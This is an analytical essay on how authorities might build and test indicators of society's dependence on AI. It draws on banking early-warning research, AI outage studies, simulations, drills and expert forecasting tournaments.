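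The same tests can also show that a result is solid. In the earlier example, unbacked reliance was 20 percent because AI ran half of all functions and 60 percent of those had a fallback. If that 60 percent becomes anything from 50 to 70 percent under stricter or more lenient definitions of a tested fallback, unbacked reliance lies between 15 and 25 percent. That is above a threshold of 10 percent under any of these definitions, but whether it is above 20 percent depends on the definition chosen. These tests measure only how much the builder's choices affect the result, so a composite could pass them all and still be unrelated to future crises.

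### One number or several

Some statisticians think that one should stop after choosing good indicators and not combine them. Their main objection, according to the handbook, is that the weights are arbitrary. A composite can also hide serious weaknesses. In the handbook's running example, a United Nations index of technological achievement, Finland and Japan have similar totals of 74 and 70 out of 100. But Finland scores 19 for patents, compared with Japan's 100, and Japan scores 36 for university enrollment in science and engineering, compared with Finland's 100.

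Unbacked reliance has the same defect. It is 20 percent in a sector where AI runs a quarter of the functions and four fifths of those lack a fallback, and also in one where AI runs every function and one fifth lack a fallback. The first sector is still early in its use of AI and has prepared badly, while the second has prepared well but has little room for mistakes.

The usual alternative to a single indicator is a dashboard, such as the table in which Aldasoro and colleagues color each country's indicators separately. In June 2017 Norway was red for foreign lending, amber for household debt service, and clear for the other two. Readers had to decide for themselves how much the red cell counted against the two clear ones. A minister who would rather not act can point to the clear cells, and nobody can check whether the same minister would have weighed them that way for another country. With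 a published formula, critics can at least see the weights and try others.

The objection is much weaker for a composite with two or three parts than for one with 15, provided the authority also publishes the parts. Detken and colleagues' indicator shows why publishing them helps. Before 2008 its domestic part was low for Germany, while the part for risks from abroad rose considerably from 2003 as German banks lent more to countries with credit booms. The total alone would not have shown that the risk came from abroad. A country whose hospitals prepare well but rely on one foreign AI provider would need the same kind of breakdown.

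### When firms try to lower their score

An indicator can become less reliable once authorities judge firms by it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control. The score for globally important banks is a well-documented case. Banks with higher scores need more capital, so they have a reason to look smaller on the day regulators measure them.

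Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, attribute around half of the year-end fall in banks' privately traded derivatives to banks lowering their scores, a temporary reduction of roughly 3 to 5 percent of global activity in these contracts. Because banks have other reasons to adjust their accounts at year-end, the underlying working paper, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes among banks that have an incentive to lower their scores with changes among banks that don't. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a study for Germany's central bank, also found reductions about twice as large at year-end as at other times.

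The Basel Committee wants banks to become less important to the system, so it publishes enough data for them to work out how their actions would change their scores. But a bank can also use the data to seem less important for just a day. The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* (2024) reports that the committee called this practice "unacceptable" and proposed using averages over the year instead of figures from a single date.

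Unbacked reliance would be easier to manipulate than bank balance sheets. Suppose a hospital group reports 20 functions. AI runs ten of them, and four of those have no fallback, so its unbacked reliance is 20 percent. If the group splits ten of the safe functions into two each, it has 30 functions and a score of 13 percent, though an outage would have the same effect. It could also have an employee approve every AI decision without reading it and report the function as run by people, or hold its fallback test on a quiet Sunday with extra staff. The authority can prevent some of this by setting the list of functions itself and choosing the test dates at short notice.

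The credit-to-GDP gap is much harder to manipulate than a figure each firm reports for itself, because it adds up the debts of a whole country and no single bank can change it much. An authority could get some of the same protection by publishing unbacked reliance only for entire sectors and attaching no penalty to a firm's own figure. Firms would then have less reason to distort their reports, but they would also have less reason to make the improvements the indicator is meant to encourage, such as a hospital training its staff to work without AI.

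## What could stand in for the missing crises?

### What zero crises prove

An authority that has built a measure of unbacked reliance has no AI crises on which to test it. The absence of crises is itself evidence, but only about how often they happen. If a country has the same chance p of a crisis every year, the chance of n crisis-free years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

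upper bound on the yearly rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Thirty countries over the four years since ChatGPT's release make 120 country-years without a crisis. If the true rate were above 2.5 percent a year, a record this long with no crises would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Beltran and colleagues' data include 39 banking crises in 33 countries, with around 50 years of data each, which is also roughly 2.5 percent a year. Even on this generous count, the record can't show that AI crises are rarer than banking crises.

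The count overstates the evidence because it treats the countries as independent. If they all use the same few AI providers and one country avoided a failure in 2024, the rest probably did too, so the record is closer to four observations than to 120. The early years may also add little evidence, because few organizations depended on AI in 2023.

| What counts as an independent observation | n | Upper bound on the yearly rate |
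|---|---|---|
| Each of 30 countries, four years | 120 | 2.5% |
| Each of 30 countries, latest year only | 30 | 9.5% |
| All countries together, four years | 4 | 53% |
| All countries together, latest year only | 1 | 95% |

If we count all countries as one, we would have to wait almost 300 crisis-free years for the bound to fall below 1 percent.

The first few crises would not help much with testing an indicator. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUC. With A for the AUC, n₁ for the number of crises and n₀ for the number of quiet periods,

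SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). The table applies it to an indicator with an AUC of 0.8, about as good as the credit-to-GDP gap, and 300 quiet periods.

| Crises | Standard error | Approximate 95% range for the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

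Three crises are too few to distinguish a good indicator from random guessing. Increasing the number of quiet periods from 300 to 3,000 would hardly help, since it lowers the standard error for three crises only from 0.1545 to 0.1540. The standard error formula also assumes that the crises are independent, which those of 2007–2008 were not.

Testing therefore needs stand-ins, smaller or different events that happen often enough to be counted. But common events tend to resemble a crisis less than rare ones do.

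### Traders without ChatGPT

Outages of AI services are the most obvious candidates, and financial economists have studied them most, because stock exchanges record the time of every trade to a fraction of a second. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, compared trading in American shares during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, a summary from Singapore Management University, they found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and checked news reports to make sure no other service had failed at the same time.

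Trading volume fell significantly during outages, by roughly 10 percent of average volume according to Chong, but by 6 percent according to Lee in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, another summary from the same university. Volume did not drop until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news and for those whose shares were mostly held by institutions that trade often.

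*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied only small private investors, using 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during the outages. This probably underestimates their use of AI, since some of them will have switched to another chatbot.

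A fall in trading during an outage shows that people were using the service, but not that anyone was harmed. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022) studied outages at stockbrokers and found the effect depended on who lost access. When customers of Robinhood, an app popular with beginners, could not trade, the stocks they favored had steadier prices and became easier to trade. When customers of older brokers could not trade, the opposite happened. An authority that wants a stand-in for an interruption should therefore measure something people need, such as completed payments, and not just activity.

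### Programmers and call center workers

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled the largest registry of AI outages so far, with 5,868 incidents at 30 providers since January 2025. Of these, 709 lasted one to 24 hours and affected software developers who use the leading AI models. Wu matched the registry with trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see when a trader releases a new automated trading program and when existing programs trade.

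| After an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI | Addresses releasing a new trading program, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Same day | 33% fewer |
| Next day | 18% fewer |
| Two days later | 34% fewer |
| Three days later | 23% more |

The second and fourth figures could be due to chance. Over the four days combined, about 15 percent fewer addresses than normal released a program. (An address is roughly a trader, though one firm may have several.) Programs already running made their most common type of trade at 99 percent of the usual rate during outages, plus or minus three percentage points. Wu explains that a program has milliseconds to win a trade, while an AI model takes seconds to answer, so nobody can use a model for the trade itself.

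These traders depend on AI to renew their software but not to run it. An authority that watched only the trades would have found no dependence, and one that stopped measuring when the service came back would have missed the dip two days later. The evidence is indirect because the blockchain does not record who uses which AI tool. But the same traders kept releasing other kinds of software at nearly the normal rate, so a general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

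Italy had a much longer interruption when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from March 31 to April 28, 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, were less likely to release software on the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italian open-source developers with similar ones elsewhere, found a significant loss of productivity during the ban. The results may differ because the studies measure output differently. Either way, the ban shows that people adapt, which they have no time to do in an outage of a few hours. The ban also came early, when few programmers had forgotten how to work without AI.

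Outages can even show that heavy users are not dependent. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies but sometimes failed without warning. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who never had during these outages, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. An indicator that treated frequent use as dependence would have wrongly ranked these agents as the most vulnerable.

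### Scoring an indicator with outages

An outage can test an indicator if the organizations that it rated as more dependent also lose more. The authority records the indicator for each organization beforehand, waits for an outage, and measures how far each one's output falls below normal for that hour and weekday. It then looks at every pair of organizations:

score = pairs in which the more dependent organization lost more ÷ all pairs

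The score can be read like an AUC. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Hospital | Unbacked reliance before the outage | Fall in appointments during it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 4% |
| C | 20% | 3% |
| D | 30% | 12% |
| E | 40% | 9% |

The indicator ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly and gets B and C and D and E the wrong way round, so it scores 0.8. With only five hospitals, this is weak evidence, because an indicator that ranked them at random would do at least as well about 12 percent of the time. The authority should also score the share of staff who use AI in the same way. If that share ranks the hospitals equally well, the expensive work of testing fallbacks has not improved the warning.

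Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used the Italian ban for something close to this test. Shares of Italian firms with greater exposure to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares of less exposed firms. The ranking was as expected, but share prices reflect the losses investors anticipate. A 9 percent difference looks large beside a two-day dip in software releases, so investors may have been pricing in a much longer ban.

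Researchers can also build an indicator from outages. An earlier version of Cheng, Lin and Zhao's *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2024) used the fall in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much of that trading relied on AI. This avoids asking anyone how dependent they are. But the estimate needs an out-of-sample test, for instance by building it from the first four outages and checking it on the last four. Another check is to ask the users. *Generative AI and Asset Management* compares a measure of investment funds' reliance on AI with a survey of their managers.

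Hundreds of reported outages provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because some belong to the same event. On July 10, 2026, the Chinese provider Moonshot opened 35 hourly reports about a single outage, which Wu counted as one. It is harder to tell whether outages at different providers are independent. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together on September 3, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that this was unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed part of its outage to a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at a computing center in Memphis that also affected other companies using it. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but until someone rules one out, the cautious choice is to count the three providers'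 failures as one event.

Wu found that 95 percent of AI providers' status reports did not give the cause of the disruption. Among the disruptions with a known cause, 27 percent began at a cloud company that the AI provider relied on, and these are the disruptions most likely to hit several providers at once.

The case for using outages is that a crisis of interruption would begin in the same way, with the same services stopping and the same staff having to manage without them. An organization that can't cope for three hours is unlikely to cope for a week. But one that copes for three hours may still fail over a week, because many losses appear only with time. A hospital can postpone a morning's paperwork until the afternoon, and staff can hide a lack of fallback for a day or two by working late. An indicator might therefore rank hospitals correctly on how well they would handle a short outage,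 which depends on how much work can wait, but wrongly on how they would handle a long one, which depends on whether anyone still knows how to do the work.

Outages could also become less useful as dependence grows. If providers become more reliable, staff will get less practice at working without AI, and the authority will have fewer chances to discover that staff have lost the ability.

The larger gap is that outages test only what happens when AI is unavailable. They don't show whether people could still correct an institution run by AI, and they reveal very little about whether people are making the same mistake. A study by He is a partial exception. Movement common to all stocks explained 11.4 percent of the variation in their prices during ChatGPT outages, compared with 17 percent at other times. This suggests that ChatGPT leads private investors to trade alike, which is a condition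 for making the same mistake together. He also argues that these investors were overreacting together, because some of the price moves later reversed, but much of that evidence is only weakly significant. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. Outages can therefore reveal that people follow a common source, but other evidence is needed to establish whether that source is wrong.

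### Near-crises

Banking researchers have tried another substitute. Casu, Clare and Saleh (2016), in *FLEWS*, predicted near-crises, or years in which a country's banks were fragile whether or not a crisis followed. They counted a year as a near-crisis if it met any of four conditions:

- the banks' capital fell by more than half a percentage point
- their capital rose by more than half a point
- their income before provisions for bad loans fell by half a percent of their assets
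- that income was below 0.05 percent of their assets

Using near-crises as a substitute for full crises gave 232 near-crisis years in 30 countries between 1980 and 2007. That is about 70 percent more cases than the 135 crisis years in lists of full crises for the same countries.

Their system gave a warning when at least two of ten indicators, such as house prices and the growth of bank assets, were unusually far above their own recent averages. Over a three-year horizon, it caught almost all near-crises and had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.60 to 0.72. When the researchers used each year's warning to predict the following year, all nine ratios were above 1, which is worse than random.

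These ratios are not comparable with those for the credit-to-GDP gap. Some of the false-alarm rates behind them exceed 100 percent, which is impossible for a share of quiet periods. The one-year figures suggest that the researchers divided false alarms by the number of near-crises. Dividing by the number of quiet countries instead gives one-year ratios of about 0.9 to 1.3, so the warning was about as good as chance. The three-year results are better largely because near-crises were so common. In 2005–2007 they made up 40 of 90 country-years, so a warning given at random would often have come true within three years.

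The number of near-crises also depends heavily on the definition. The share of all years counted as near-crises would have been 59 percent with limits a fifth as large and 15 percent with limits twice as large. The second condition is also odd, because it counts a rise in capital, which normally makes banks safer. It nevertheless accounts for more cases than any other condition.

Whether near-crises can stand in for crises depends on how closely the two are linked. Casu and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship, but it is weak. Their estimates imply a 22 percent chance that a near-crisis year was also a crisis year, compared with 13 percent for other years. Iceland had 22 near-crisis years and five crisis years, while Mexico had six near-crisis years and 18 crisis years. An indicator could therefore predict near-crises very well and still be of little use for predicting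 crises.

For AI, an authority could define a near-crisis by loosening its rule for a full crisis. An interruption might count if services in one sector fell 10 percent below normal for six hours. A common error might count if a faulty update reached many hospitals but someone found it within three days. A loss of correction might count if an agency needed a month to make its AI system apply a new rule. The main advantage of near-crises over outages is that they can include failures in which every service keeps running. The argument for using them to stand in for full crises is that large failures usually start as small ones that nobody stops, which is why airlines collect reports of near-collisions.

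But someone stopped these small crises, which may be a sign of health. Hospitals that check more also find more errors, so an indicator chosen because it predicts reported near-crises could warn about the most careful hospitals. Casu and colleagues compared their near-crises with 135 years of real crises and found only a weak link, but nobody can make that comparison for AI yet.

### What older technologies can show

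Some other technologies that societies depend on have failed. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and prevented them from restarting. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Yet airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

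The episode is good evidence that dependence can be large even when the share of users is modest, because the customers included many organizations that other people rely on. It also allows a comparison between affected airlines. Delta Air Lines canceled around 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up, while its main American rivals recovered sooner. A researcher could calculate each airline's unbacked reliance from records made before July 2024 and see whether Delta's was the highest. If it was not, the measure would need to be improved before anyone used it for AI.

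However, the CrowdStrike fault was obvious because screens turned blue, so the case does not show how long people would take to notice a shared error. Airline staff also had not lost any skill to the security software, because it did a job no person had ever done.

Cockpit automation is a better guide to lost skill. On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew misread the situation, let it stall and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. One accident can't show that automation had eroded the pilots' skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues looked for such erosion by testing 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next. If AI has the same effect,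 testing whether doctors can still type a note would miss the more important loss, that of the ability to notice when something in the note makes no sense.

Aviation differs from most uses of AI in ways that make it look safer. Pilots must pass regular simulator tests and sit at the controls throughout the flight, whereas nobody tests whether a benefits officer can still decide a claim unaided. Flying also became much safer during the decades when automation spread. An indicator based on pilots' lost skills would have risen while deaths per flight fell, and anyone scoring it would have recorded decades of false alarms.

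Analogies to other technologies may help, because people stop practicing what a machine does for them whether or not it uses AI. The main objection is that researchers choose cases such as CrowdStrike and Air France because something went wrong. A fair test also needs technologies that people came to depend on without any crisis, such as pocket calculators, which replaced mental arithmetic in shops and offices. Otherwise researchers can't count false alarms. Even a careful list would be short. With ten technologies, three of which led to a crisis, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.17, which is too large to distinguish a good indicator from a useless one.

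### Switching AI off on purpose

An authority can ask organizations to switch off their AI systems for a day, rather than wait for an outage, and compare the loss with what the indicator predicted. Netflix has run a similar test on its own servers for more than a decade. Its software shuts them down at random during working hours, so that engineers are at their desks to fix any weaknesses this exposes.

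*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with people. Ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, gave up chatbots for four working days and kept a diary. They put tasks off, accepted lower quality and underestimated how long work would take. Some asked colleagues for help, though they had come to see this as burdening others, and a few found the answers better than a chatbot's.

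The study came close to testing an indicator, but the researchers did not measure how much less work people did. Before the study, participants filled in a dependence questionnaire scored from 6 to 36. The participant with the lowest score, 16, used chatbots more than 20 times a day, while another who used them six to ten times a day scored 26. Four days of output figures would have shown whether the questionnaire or the number of uses better predicted how much less work they did. Relying on volunteers can also distort such a test. One participant said she would not have joined if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she could not have done it without ChatGPT.

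For that reason the authority should draw the dates at random. It also needs to test many organizations. If a benefits office decides 1,000 claims on a normal day, with a standard deviation of 50, a drop to 960 on the day of the test could easily be chance. If 25 such offices lose 4 percent on average, the standard error is only 1 percent and the loss is almost certainly real. The authority can then see whether offices with a predicted loss of 20 percent lose more than those with a predicted loss of 5 percent, and whether their actual loss is close to 20 percent.

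The measure of unbacked reliance already includes the result of a fallback test, so using it to predict another test of the same kind shows only that the two tests agree. A fairer trial would compare it with the organization's total output during a longer interruption or the next real outage.

Of these substitutes, planned interruptions come closest to what an authority wants to know, because they directly measure whether an organization can carry on. An agency could also run other drills. It could plant wrong recommendations in several offices on the same morning and count the hours until someone raises the alarm, or change a minor rule and time how long its AI system takes to apply it everywhere. These drills test whether people can correct a particular system, but no authority could stage a small-scale test of whether citizens could still change the course of an economy run by AI.

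The main objection is that a drill is milder than a crisis. When one hospital switches off its AI, another across town can take its urgent patients, and the AI provider's engineers are free to help. In a real crisis, both hospitals would be affected at once. Staff in a drill also know that the system will be back the next day, and no responsible manager would leave an emergency department without it for a week as a test.

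An authority can narrow that gap by varying the length of the test. Suppose a records department loses 2 percent of its output in an hour without AI, 5 percent in a day and 20 percent over three days. The loss grows as the backlog builds, so a forecast for a full week based on the one-day figure would be far too low. If the loss shrinks by the third day, as it seems to have done among Italian programmers, staff are finding ways to cope. A department that handles old records can run this test without endangering anyone, though the results may not hold for an intensive care unit.

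## Can simulations and expert forecasts supply the missing evidence?

An authority can use a computer model to repeatedly test the effects of switching off a country's main AI provider for a week, something no responsible authority would do in reality. It can also ask people who study AI for forecasts and check some of them within a year or two. A third option, drawn from ecology, is to watch how quickly a system recovers from small shocks.

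### An artificial crisis among ten firms

Economists already simulate banking crises. *To bail-out or to bail-in?* (2014) uses a model in which households, firms and banks follow simple rules. A firm that can't pay its wages asks a few randomly chosen banks for credit and takes the cheapest offer. If it can't borrow enough, it goes bankrupt. A crisis can develop from many such bankruptcies without the modeler choosing when it happens.

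A model of AI dependence would have providers in place of banks and fallback capacity in place of credit. For example, it could have ten firms of equal size, each with AI running 60 percent of its functions. Six use provider A and four use provider B, which has enough computers to serve five firms. One of A's customers has no fallback, two have staff who can take over all the AI's work, and three plan to move to B if they need to. B's customers plan to move to A if they need to.

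When A fails, B has to serve seven firms with capacity for five, so each gets five sevenths of the AI work it needs. Together the seven lose as much AI work as two firms normally use, and the firm without a fallback loses all of its own. The total loss is three firms' worth of AI work, so the ten firms' output falls by 3 × 60% ÷ 10, or 18 percent. The second column of the table shows what happens if the two firms with trained staff let those staff go and plan to move to B as well.

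| | Two firms keep trained staff | No firm keeps trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that B must serve | 7 | 9 |
| Share of their AI work that B can do | 71% | 56% |
| Fall in the ten firms' output | 18% | 30% |
| Unbacked reliance before the failure | 6% | 6% |

If a crisis means output below 75 percent of normal, only the second case is a crisis. But unbacked reliance is the same in both, because nine of the ten firms passed their fallback tests. Each ran its test alone, when the other provider had room for one more customer. An authority could correct the measure by counting only trained staff as a fallback, which would put unbacked reliance at 48 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

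To score an indicator properly, an analyst would run the model thousands of times with different numbers of trained staff, different spare capacity and different failures. The analyst would record the indicator before each failure and the loss after it, then count hits and false alarms, as is done for banking crises. Some runs must end without a crisis, or the analyst can't count false alarms. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review of warnings for climate tipping points, where real cases are also scarce.

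### AI investors in a run on a fund

The ten firms follow invented rules. When the question is how AI systems behave, researchers can put real ones into the model.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, did this with a simplified version of a bank run. A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must decide whether to redeem their share or stay. Redeeming pays 1 immediately. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so every redemption hurts the investors who stay. If W investors redeem, staying pays

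(50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems and 0.79 if all 29 others do. It breaks even with redeeming at 20 redemptions, so the best choice depends on what the others do. Below 0.5 redeeming is always better, and above about 0.77 staying is.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. The first kind, Q-learning agents, started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error. After each result, an agent moved its estimate of the chosen option's payoff a tenth of the way toward that result. The researchers trained these agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The other investors were 30 separate runs of DeepSeek's language model R1, which received the rules in writing and made decisions without practice.

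| Situation | Q-learning agents | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | All redeem | All redeem |
| In between | All redeem below θ ≈ 0.56, all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay |
| Strong economy | All stay | All stay |
| Strong economy, but the fund may default | Strong tendency to redeem | All stay |

In the last row, the fund pays double with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is the same as before, so the risk should make no difference to investors who care only about averages. But the risk misled the Q-learning agents because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect, in which a cat that has burned itself on a hot stove avoids cold ones too.

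Suppose θ is 0.8 and an agent correctly values staying at 1.6. Each default cuts that estimate by a tenth, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The chance of five defaults in any given five rounds is about one in 3,000, so this is likely to happen at some point in a long training run. From then on the agent redeems and gets 1 every time, except when it experiments at random. Only those experiments can show it that staying was better, and they become rarer as training goes on.

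The language model's written reasoning points to a different explanation for the split. In some runs, the model assumed that the other participants would stay for the higher return. In the rest, it assumed that they would take the safe payment or were equally likely to do either. All runs had identical instructions and the researchers had set randomness to zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the reasoning.

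When each investor instead got its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy, the reasoning in every run was that investors should redeem if their reading was below a certain level, and redemptions came close to what theory predicts. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarizes the experiments, suggests that such private information might remedy the unpredictability.

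These results raise a problem for one proposed measure of shared behavior, the number of firms that use the same AI model. Thirty copies of one model would score worst on this measure, but their decisions split in exactly the conditions where a run was possible. The Q-learning agents each had their own estimates and still ran together. Shared behavior therefore depends on how the systems learn and what information they receive, as well as on who supplies them.

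These results do not show that copies of a model are safely diverse. The copies disagreed only where the theory allows two outcomes, and gave the same answer wherever one choice was clearly better. If a faulty update made the wrong choice look clearly better, they might well all make it. The experiment also covers only one language model and one game, so other models could split differently.

### Does the model only repeat its author's assumptions?

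The ten-firm model produced a crisis of interruption because its author made a provider fail. It could not produce 400 hospitals with allergies missing from their records, because it doesn't simulate errors. An indicator that scores well on such a model has been tested only against the crisis its author imagined, and the author may have designed the indicator with that same crisis in mind.

The usual reply is that simulations can still rule out indicators. If an indicator fails in every plausible model, regardless of the number of providers or the speed of contagion, there is little reason to expect it to work in reality. Unbacked reliance measured with solo rehearsals has this kind of fault, because it misleads whenever spare capacity is limited, whatever the exact numbers.

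I find no way around one weakness in the reply, which is that somebody has to decide which models are plausible.

Many of the economic models that central banks used before 2008 left out banks, so a good indicator of bank fragility could have failed a test in every one of those models. An authority should therefore ask people with opposing views of AI to build the models it uses to test indicators, and should keep rejected indicators on file in case a new model includes what they measure.

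We can sometimes learn about real crises from simulated ones. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, 2022) describes a neural network that was trained only on a simulated magnet-like system as it changed from one state to another, and that then detected approaching changes in real and simulated climate systems with considerable success. The explanation from physics is that very different systems behave alike near certain kinds of transition, but there is no comparable theory for hospitals and benefit offices.

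### Asking experts

Structured elicitation collects expert opinion and tests how reliable the experts are. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, experts first answer calibration questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For AI dependence, one question might be how many hours the longest AI outage of the previous quarter lasted. Experts give a range that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. If an expert's ranges contain only nine of 20 answers, they are far too narrow, and the analyst gives that expert less weight on the questions nobody can check. Analysts can also correct everyone's answers for a shared bias. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints experts' median forecasts of focal events beside versions adjusted for pessimism.

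Forecasting tournaments compare people's predictions with what later happens. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the predictions for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

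Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the rule either. An authority that pays for expert forecasts should therefore compare them with a simple extrapolation.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a later survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

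| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 2% solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

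The forecasts of test scores were fairly good, but those of AI revenue and public concern were off by a factor of two or three, with revenue forecast too low and concern too high. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would still have led to a forecast of at most about $19 billion. Dependence on AI is more like revenue and public concern than like a test score, so the less accurate forecasts are the relevant ones.

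Newer forecasts have also lagged behind AI progress. In April and May 2026, experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

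An authority cannot tell from any of this whose forecast of a crisis to believe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. A decade without an AI crisis would also be only weak evidence for favoring an expert who puts the yearly chance of one at 0.5 percent over an expert who puts it at 3 percent.

### Predictions that come due within a year

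Smaller events can be scored much sooner. An authority could ask for the probability that an AI outage will cut a sector's output by at least a tenth for six hours in the coming year. An indicator can compete too, once an analyst has converted its values into probabilities by a rule fixed in advance. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

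The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Sector | Forecast from unbacked reliance | Forecast from AI use | Last year's frequency | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 70% | 90% | 50% | Yes |
| Benefit offices | 60% | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| Courts | 20% | 10% | 10% | No |
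| Payments | 40% | 50% | 20% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.11** | **0.19** | **0.14** | |

Unbacked reliance does best here, and AI use does worse than repeating last year's frequency. But four questions are weak evidence. If one indicator's advantage averages 0.05 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 60 independent questions to distinguish that advantage from luck. With 20 regions and several sectors, an authority might collect that many in two years, provided one large outage doesn't determine most of the answers.

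The wording of a question can matter more than the forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of several hundred experts, asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a "yes" by 2027 only a 2 percent chance. He noticed that the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after a solution is published, which made a "yes" by then almost impossible. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports, but Mayland's forecast will probably still get a nearly perfect score. Similarly, if an authority waited for an official inquiry before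 recording an AI failure, it would reward forecasters for predicting that the inquiry would be slow.

Another question asked panel members what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the institute reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. Someone could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

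The questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also mostly concern what AI can do and how much people use it. One forecast is that AI will assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. That will be easy to check, but it measures use rather than dependence.

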